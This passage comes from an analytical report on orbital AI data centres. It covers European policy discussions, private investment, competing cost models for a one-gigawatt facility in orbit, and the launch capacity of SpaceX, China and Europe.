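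### The Brussels workshop

The Brussels workshop on May 13, 2026 gave the Commission a chance to hear from the people who would build these satellites. EU Space reported that participants agreed that demonstrators should come first and that orbital data centers would add to Europe's computing on the ground, not replace it. Speakers also thought the strategic stakes were high enough for Europe to start coordinating now.

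Commission official Zuzana Mazanova wanted to know which problems are really better solved in orbit than on the ground. Another Commission official, Keith Sequeira of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds startups, complained that the EU too often waits to see what everyone else does and then has to catch up, and wanted it to take calculated risks earlier.

Both positions are compatible with a small demonstrator, but they would conflict over a flagship because the EU might have to commit the money before Mazanova's question was answered.

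Workshop participants hadn't chosen between one large structure and a constellation of many satellites. The choice affects what Europe should develop first, because a large structure needs robots to assemble it and a constellation needs satellites that are cheap to mass-produce. There were no common standards, and business models were largely unproven. The workshop ended without a budget or a chosen project. Its follow-up was an online hub where interested companies and researchers could stay in touch.

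### Private capital and Starcloud

ESPI estimates nearly €70 million in private investment across 13 deals. Its yearly figures end in 2024 and add up to €65 million, almost half of it from 2023. The estimate is probably too low for the period to late 2025. ESPI separately lists €26 million in funding for Starcloud, which started in 2024. All the deals counted for that year came to only €13 million, so at least half of Starcloud's money must have arrived in 2025. Adding that half to the €65 million brings the total to about €78 million.

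ESPI also found that private investment in the United States was almost ten times Europe's. Even if no other region received any of the €78 million, Europe's share would be about €7 million.

Starcloud has since raised $170 million (about €150 million) in a single round, roughly twice the worldwide total that ESPI had counted over five years.

Starcloud's European founders probably built it in the United States because they could raise more money there. Europe's public investment falls far short of making up the difference. Since 2021 the EIC has put €300 million into space technologies, which is the smallest amount for any of its six main areas and only twice what one American startup raised in a single round.

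Lack of capital can't be the whole explanation, though. Starcloud had raised only about €26 million when it launched its first satellite, and some European space companies have raised much more. D-Orbit, the Italian company whose spacecraft ran outside developers' software in 2022, completed a €150 million round in 2024, about the same size as Starcloud's later round. Its lead investor was Japanese, but D-Orbit didn't have to move to the United States to get the money.

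D-Orbit already earned money by carrying small satellites to their orbits, whereas Starcloud had flown one test satellite and was asking investors to believe in a huge future market. One comparison can't prove much about investors in general, but it suggests that Europe has more trouble raising money for speculative space companies than for the space industry as a whole.

Access to rockets doesn't explain why Starcloud is in the United States either, since the Belgian startup EDGX also launched its computer with SpaceX. Customers are probably part of the reason. The United States has most of the largest buyers of AI computing and by far the biggest military space budget, so investors can more easily imagine who would pay for computing in orbit.

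If so, ESA or a European defense ministry could help by promising to buy a certain amount of onboard analysis or computing time once a satellite was working. The company could show that contract to investors, and the public buyer would pay nothing if the satellite failed. A research grant, by contrast, pays for work whether or not anyone wants the result. A first European demonstrator would probably need both a grant and a purchase contract, because few investors would accept all the technical risk for one modest customer.

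### The case against a flagship

A European orbital data center would compete for funding with space projects that Europe needs more urgently. IRIS², the EU's planned constellation for secure communications, was expected to cost €10.6 billion when the Commission signed the contract in December 2024, with about €6.5 billion from public funds. Governments are also subsidizing the Ariane 6 rocket and helping startups develop new launchers. The data center would depend on both kinds of project, for secure links to the ground and for launches.

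Defense is the other large demand on the budget. The Commission's 2025 proposal allocated about €131 billion to defense, security and space together, as one part of the Competitiveness Fund. Under Costa's plan, defense spending would rise by 232% from the current budget, much faster than research spending. Space projects could lose funding to ammunition and air defense, but the increase could also help a computing satellite with a military use, since a defense ministry may be the easiest customer to find.

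Europe could instead fund only components and onboard processing. The EU says a satellite image can take up to 24 hours to reach an analyst, and a computer on the satellite could shorten the delay at modest cost. Better radiators, laser links and radiation-tolerant computers would also be useful on ordinary satellites, so the money wouldn't be wasted if orbital data centers never became competitive.

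Onboard processing wouldn't solve one of the problems ESPI cites in its favor. ESPI points to an estimate that Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites observe only 28% of the floods they could, mainly because of clouds. An onboard computer can save bandwidth by discarding cloudy images, but it can't reveal the flooding beneath the clouds. Europe would need radar satellites or more frequent passes to detect those floods.

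*Orbital Data Centres*, from the skeptical newsletter orbitalforesight, argues that the near-term market is almost certainly smaller than many advocates imply, though possibly more valuable. It says investors and governments should ask which computing jobs are economically better in orbit, not just which are possible there, which is close to Mazanova's question. Urgent analysis of satellite images may well be better in orbit, but nobody has yet shown an advantage for renting ordinary cloud servers to Europeans. A flagship that tried to cover every use would hide that difference.

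### How much Europe gains by waiting

Europe could also save money by waiting to learn from other projects. ADA Space is testing a 10-kilowatt cooling system, and Google plans to launch two prototype satellites for Project Suncatcher by early 2027. By 2030 Europe should know much more about whether processors and radiators last, how far launch prices have fallen, and whether anyone pays for the service. It would also buy newer chips. SpaceX has until November 2033 to get its first Starmind satellite working, so a delay of a few years may matter less than the headlines suggest.

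Sequeira's complaint applies here. A country that waits can lose its engineers to companies abroad, and its industry may have to accept technical standards that others wrote. These harms are real but hard to measure, and they are much smaller if Europe keeps its engineers busy with components and test satellites.

Competitors don't publish everything they learn. The public results from Chenguang-1 leave out how long its server can run at full load, one of the first things a European designer would want to know. Companies have even less reason to publish their failures. Europe can see whether foreign satellites launch and find customers, but it will probably need a satellite of its own to measure temperatures, chip failures and solar panel wear.

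## Cost of a one-gigawatt orbital data center and the rockets it needs

Europe's lag in orbital data centers would be expensive only if orbit became a cheaper place to run AI than the ground. Otherwise, Europe could lose little beyond a few specialized uses. Nobody has built a large orbital data center, so the evidence comes from cost models. In all of them, data centers on the ground are cheaper at today's launch prices.

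### The ESPI–Munich model

A team at the Technical University of Munich under Alessandro Golkar built the most detailed European model for ESPI's November 2025 report. It compares a data center on the ground with two ways of putting one gigawatt of AI hardware into a sun-synchronous orbit. The monolithic design has 96 units of about 10 megawatts each, which robots would maintain. The constellation has 6,700 satellites of 150 kilowatts each, which would not be repaired.

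The team assumed SpaceX's Starship could carry 87.5 tonnes to this orbit for $10 million a flight, or $114 per kilogram. Ordinary computer hardware would last two years in orbit, compared with about five on the ground. The first set of chips and servers costs $19.2 billion regardless of location. ESPI lists the price of ground electricity as one cent per kilowatt-hour, but the figures in the cost table match a more realistic ten cents.

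The model assumes very cheap spacecraft. Each satellite would cost about $2.9 million to build without its computers, which would cost about the same again. ADA Space's customers pay an average of $4.5 million for a satellite with a small fraction of the power. The Munich prices therefore depend on mass production that no satellite maker has yet achieved for this kind of spacecraft.

The study's cost tables give these results for one gigawatt, in billions of dollars:

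| | Ground | Monolithic | Constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, including launch | 29.7 | 31.3 | 55.8 |
| Running costs per year, including new chips | 9.0 | 12.8 | 28.6 |
| Total over five years | 75 | 95 | 199 |

Over five years, the monolithic design costs 27% more than a data center on the ground, and the constellation costs 2.7 times as much. Small satellites need more supporting equipment for each chip. When the chips wear out, the operator also has to discard solar panels, radiators and lasers that could have lasted much longer. The study's summary equations put the monolithic design's running costs lower, at $11.4 billion a year.

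The model leaves out the higher interest that lenders would charge on such a risky project, and it gives no margins of error. ESPI also notes that no company sells robots that can assemble a structure of this size in orbit.

### The launch bill

The published summary omits the mass per kilowatt, but it can be calculated from the launch costs. Launching the monolithic design costs $2.96 million per megawatt. At $114 per kilogram, that pays for about 26,000 kilograms per megawatt, or 26 kilograms per kilowatt. The same calculation gives 107 kilograms per kilowatt for the constellation.

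A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the monolithic design weighs 26,000 tonnes. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, which Turyshev converts to about $3,360 per kilogram. The launch bill is then:

- at today's list price, 26 million kilograms × $3,360 = $87 billion
- at a hoped-for $200 per kilogram, 26 million kilograms × $200 = $5.2 billion

The first figure is almost three times the entire construction cost of the ground data center. The second is about a sixth of it.

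Today's launch price is uncertain. ESPI says outside customers pay $8,000 to $15,000 per kilogram on average, while several other models use a starting price of about $1,500, roughly the best price for SpaceX's larger Falcon Heavy.

Estimates of the mass vary just as widely. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked of 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses that figure to get a launch bill of just $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. Turyshev's engineering estimate is 34 to 59 kilograms, with 40 as the working figure. The table shows the launch bill for one gigawatt in billions of dollars:

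| Mass estimate | kg per kW | At $3,360/kg | At $1,500/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10 | 34 | 15 | 2 |
| Munich, monolithic | 26 | 87 | 39 | 5 |
| Turyshev | 40 | 134 | 60 | 8 |
| Munich, constellation | 107 | 360 | 161 | 21 |

Europe's ASCEND design is close to Turyshev's estimate. Its planned rocket would carry one 770-kilowatt block weighing up to 35 tonnes, or about 45 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk's figure looks much too low for anything engineers could build soon.

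The Munich figure of 26 kilograms per kilowatt is probably too low as well. Its launch costs imply only about 1.8 kilograms of solar equipment per kilowatt, while Turyshev assumes 16.9. Using Turyshev's solar mass would raise the monolithic design to about 41 kilograms per kilowatt and add $1.7 billion to launch costs at the Munich price, or $51 billion at the Falcon 9 list price.

### Chip lifetime matters most once launches are cheap

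These five-year totals for the monolithic design, calculated from the study's cost tables, show which assumptions matter by changing one or two at a time. The ground data center costs $75 billion over the same period.

| Assumptions | Five-year cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| As in the study | 95 |
| Launches at $3,360/kg | 293 |
| Launches at $200/kg | 100 |
| Free launches | 88 |
| Chips last five years | 64 |
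| Chips last five years, launches at $200/kg | 68 |
| Chips last five years, launches at $3,360/kg | 210 |

At today's level, the launch price has by far the largest effect on cost. Below a few hundred dollars per kilogram, it matters much less, and chip lifetime becomes the largest factor. If chips lasted only two years, the monolithic design would cost $13 billion more than a data center on the ground, even if SpaceX launched it for free.

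The design breaks even when chips last about 3.3 years, which agrees with ESPI's threshold of just over three. With five-year chips, it would break even at a launch price of about $345 per kilogram. ESPI gives two thresholds for the launch price, about $400 per kilogram in the main text and under $150 in the description of the model. Different assumptions about chip lifetime could explain much of that gap.

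The two-year lifetime may be too pessimistic. Companies in the field told ESPI to expect about five years, but the Munich team found no peer-reviewed evidence for this. Google's radiation test, published the same month, supports the companies' estimate, at least for well-shielded chips in a low orbit. It provides less evidence about ordinary failures, which technicians in data centers on the ground fix by replacing the part.

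The cost of those repairs is the weakest part of the model. The model puts maintenance at $2.6 billion a year on the ground but only about $20 million a year in orbit, where robots would do the work. If the robots cost as much to run as ground maintenance, they would add $13 billion over five years, more than the $10 billion advantage the orbital design gains from five-year chips.

Estimates of ground costs also differ. Van Berkel puts construction at $35 billion to $60 billion, considerably more than the Munich team does, but energy, labor, maintenance and taxes at only about $0.9 billion a year. The Munich model puts running costs other than new chips at $5.2 billion a year. Higher construction costs on the ground make orbit more competitive at first, but low running costs favor the ground more with every year the building stays in use.

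### More optimistic estimates

Google's Suncatcher paper (Agüera y Arcas et al.) compares only launch costs with the cost of electricity on Earth, though it is often cited as evidence that orbital data centers will soon be profitable. Its example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts. At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its five-year life. This is similar to the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centers spend on electricity each year. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

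The paper leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which a ground data center doesn't have to pay to get its electricity. It also leaves out chips and buildings, and the team says it isn't a full economic analysis. The paper shows that launch costs could stop being the main obstacle, but not that orbit would be cheaper.

The $200 price is a projection. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, the price would fall from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 to $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX launched another 370,000 tonnes, which would take roughly 180 Starship flights a year. With about 70% fewer flights, it would still fall to about $300.

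Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a fuller optimistic estimate. A one-gigawatt data center on the ground would cost $37.6 billion per five-year cycle. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter computers.

Forethought's result comes mainly from cheap launches and chips that mostly survive, not from unusually light satellites. In its slow scenario, 1,095 Starship flights deliver about 4 gigawatts, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt, almost exactly Turyshev's working figure. Forethought assumes that failures remove about 9% of the computing power each year, whereas the Munich team assumes that the operator replaces half of all chips every year. Forethought also includes the cost of making up for the failures in its model, which takes nearly 40%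 more solar panels, radiators and other supporting equipment over five years.

Forethought expects a Starship launch to cost SpaceX about $475 per kilogram if it throws the whole rocket away, $228 if it reuses only the booster, and $93 if both stages fly ten times. Customers would pay more. Google's team calculates that even with a 75% profit margin, the price could fall below $250 per kilogram after ten uses. That price would suit many satellite operators, but it would be too high for a SpaceX competitor that could pay no more than $100 per kilogram and still break even.

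### More skeptical estimates

Turyshev estimates that ground infrastructure, excluding chips, costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match this with a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital operator could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount.

The Munich model barely passes this test. Its monolithic design costs about $360 per kilogram to build and launch, or $9,300 per kilowatt at 26 kilograms per kilowatt. The model assumes the low prices that Turyshev says orbital data centers need, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

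Turyshev also accounts for the computing lost when satellites fail early. If 10% of satellites failed each year, the cost of each unit of computing over five years would rise by 27%, and at 20% it would rise by 58%. Orbital hardware also loses value as chips on the ground improve, because an operator can't easily install newer ones in orbit. If chips on the ground improved by 20% a year and 10% of satellites failed each year, the combined increase would be 93%.

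*Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost in orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on the ground today. That ratio would fall to between 1.5 and 1.8 if launches became two-thirds cheaper and satellites weighed half as much. Even with full Starship economics and few failures, orbit would still cost 10% more.

Their cost estimate is higher than Forethought's partly because their central case assumes launches at about $500 per kilogram and failure rates of 10% to 30%. They also say that radiation can destroy unprotected electronics in 30 to 50 days. This is hard to reconcile with Google's test, although Google assumed substantial shielding, so the 10% to 30% failure rates may be too high. If so, the true cost is probably closer to their best case than their central one.

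Engineer Andrew McCalip's calculator puts the cost of one gigawatt in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. Yet McCalip calls the economics "really close" for SpaceX and its AI business xAI, in an Ars Technica interview quoted in Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026). SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost and keep the profit from the computing, which a European or Chinese company without its own cheap rocket can't do.

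### A constellation that can't train large models

The Munich team designed both systems for training AI models, but van Berkel argues that a constellation would be very bad at it. Bisection bandwidth, the data per second that can pass between one half of the system and the other, largely determines how fast computers can combine their results during training.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 server racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, joined by today's 100-gigabit lasers. The ground network can move 28,800 terabytes per second between its halves. The satellites could move about 2 terabytes per second if arranged in a flat grid, and about 10 if arranged in a cube. Training would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit, although van Berkel calls this only a rough indication.

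Google's proposed links would be a hundred times faster, but the network would still be much slower than one on the ground. Van Berkel finds that packing the same computing power into fewer, larger satellites would make the problem worse, because fewer links would connect the two halves of the network. The monolithic design has only 96 spacecraft, so it would need even faster links to train one model on the full gigawatt.

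Van Berkel is more hopeful about using satellites to answer users' questions, because a single satellite could hold the whole model. A constellation should therefore compete for that kind of work. The Munich estimate of 2.7 times the ground cost is far too low for a constellation that trains large models.

### How many flights it would take

To launch the one-gigawatt data center in this example, an operator would need enough rocket capacity for 26,000 tonnes. It would also need to launch about 7,000 tonnes of replacement parts a year, assuming the study's two-year chip lifetime.

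| Rocket | Payload per flight | Flights to build | Flights a year for replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship (SpaceX) | 87.5 t, as the Munich team assumes | 297 | 80 |
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | 22 t | 1,182 | 319 |
| Zhuque-3 (China) | About 18 t, planned with booster recovery | 1,440 | 390 |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | About 15 t | 1,730 | 470 |
| Lijian-2 (China) | 8 t | 3,250 | 880 |
| Long March 12 (China) | About 6 t | 4,330 | 1,170 |

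The Falcon 9 and Zhuque-3 payloads are for ordinary low orbits. Both rockets would carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit, so they would need more flights than the table shows. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, each figure for the flights needed to build the data center would be about 50% higher.

The European Parliament's research service gives a lower figure of probably more than a hundred launches for a complete data center (EPRS, 2026). That is plausible for a smaller facility or a much bigger rocket, but too low for a one-gigawatt facility using any rocket flying today.

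### SpaceX has the only rocket close to the task

Van Berkel reports that SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025, and Forethought gives a total of 165 for the year. Fully loaded, 165 flights could lift about 3,600 tonnes. The example needs almost twice that each year just for replacements, so the Falcon fleet could never finish the system, even if it launched nothing else.

Starship could launch a one-gigawatt data center in about as many flights as all the world's rockets made in 2025. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, according to Forethought. SpaceX had caught boosters with the launch tower and flown one of them again, but it hadn't yet caught or reused the upper stage. The main difficulty was building a heat shield that could survive re-entry without expensive repairs.

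Whether launch prices fall to the level these models require depends on reusing the upper stage. Forethought estimates that reusing only the booster would bring the price to $228 per kilogram, more than twice its break-even point. It thinks orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but doubts that they will do a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Bain & Company expects them to start scaling up in the early 2030s.

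### China has many rockets but little lift

China has several new medium-sized rockets. CAS Space launched its second Lijian-2 on November 3, 2026, carrying 18 satellites for the Qianfan internet constellation, also called Spacesail. Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026) reports that the company's Lijian rockets had put a little over 27 tonnes into orbit in 18 launches. At 26 kilograms per kilowatt, a data center with that total mass would have a capacity of about 1 megawatt.

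China made about 90 launches in 2025. If each had carried Lijian-2's full 8 tonnes, they would have lifted 720 tonnes, enough for 28 megawatts of computing. At that rate, launching a gigawatt would take 36 years, even if China launched no other satellites and replaced no worn-out parts.

Reusable boosters would help China launch more often without building a complete rocket every time. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but neither landed its first stage. Even with regular landings, China's reusable rockets would be about the size of Falcon 9, which is too small for a one-gigawatt data center. China's closest equivalent to Starship is Long March 9, which should carry 150 tonnes to low orbit. Forethought expects the rocket to first fly between 2030 and 2033, so Orbital Chenguang's plan for gigawatt-scale centers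 by 2035 would leave at most five years to go from the first flight to hundreds of flights.

China's launch prices are another obstacle. At the 40,000 yuan per kilogram that a Chinese rocket designer quoted to Yicai, launching the 26,000-tonne example would cost just over 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. If Orbital Chenguang could borrow its entire 57.7 billion yuan and spent it all on launches, it could put about 55 megawatts into orbit.

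At 18 satellites per flight, the Qianfan internet constellation alone would need more than 550 Lijian-2 launches to reach 10,000 satellites. Launch supply is already short, so Analysys Mason expects orbital data centers worldwide to get lower launch priority than constellations that can earn money sooner.

### Europe would need decades or someone else's rocket

Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025, and its manufacturer wants to reach about ten flights a year. At that rate, launching the one-gigawatt data center in the example would take more than 170 years. Europe's new small rockets carry around a tonne or less, which is enough for test satellites but too little for a project of this size. Themis, Europe's main reusable prototype, is designed to test landing a first stage and can't put anything into orbit.

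ESPI cites an ESA estimate of €3,700 to €4,700 per kilogram for Ariane 6. Launching 26,000 tonnes would cost about €96 billion to €122 billion, nearly as much as the €131 billion the European Commission proposed for defense, security and space over seven years. EPRS reports that ESA is aiming for €280 per kilogram with a new super-heavy rocket, which would reduce the cost to about €7 billion. But Forethought finds no ESA program comparable to Starship, and ASCEND's environmental case also depends on a heavy rocket that doesn't exist.

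European companies could buy Starship flights instead. That might be the cheapest way to build a large European data center in orbit, but its operator would then rely entirely on a competitor, SpaceX, to launch replacements for worn-out chips. US export rules effectively bar Chinese companies from buying these flights, so a shortage of domestic rockets would constrain China more than Europe.

### When rockets start to set the pace

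Policy and money determine how quickly projects of 50 to 200 kilowatts proceed. One Ariane 6 could easily carry a 50-kilowatt satellite, so launch capacity has little to do with Europe's lack of a demonstrator. Orbital Chenguang's first constellation, at 200 kilowatts, would weigh about 13 tonnes and need two Lijian-2 flights if its satellites resembled Chenguang-1.

Launch capacity becomes the limit at around 10 megawatts. ASCEND's first commercial version would weigh about 450 tonnes and need 30 Ariane 6 flights, or three years of the rocket's planned output. Lifting the same mass would take 56 Lijian-2 flights. A determined government could fit in that many launches over several years, but only by delaying other satellites. Even with full political support, neither China nor Europe could launch a one-gigawatt data center with its current rockets.

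Launch capacity also depends partly on policy, because governments influence how quickly better rockets arrive. In an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, Golkar, whose team built the cost model, calls "frequent and low-cost access to space" a key driver for large infrastructure in orbit. For now, Golkar hopes Europe will lead in a "technology niche" of orbital computing. For a European government that wants to be able to build a one-gigawatt orbital data center later, a reusable heavy rocket is a better first investment than a large data center. Europe could use the rocket for communications, defense and science even if computing in orbit never became cheaper than on the ground.
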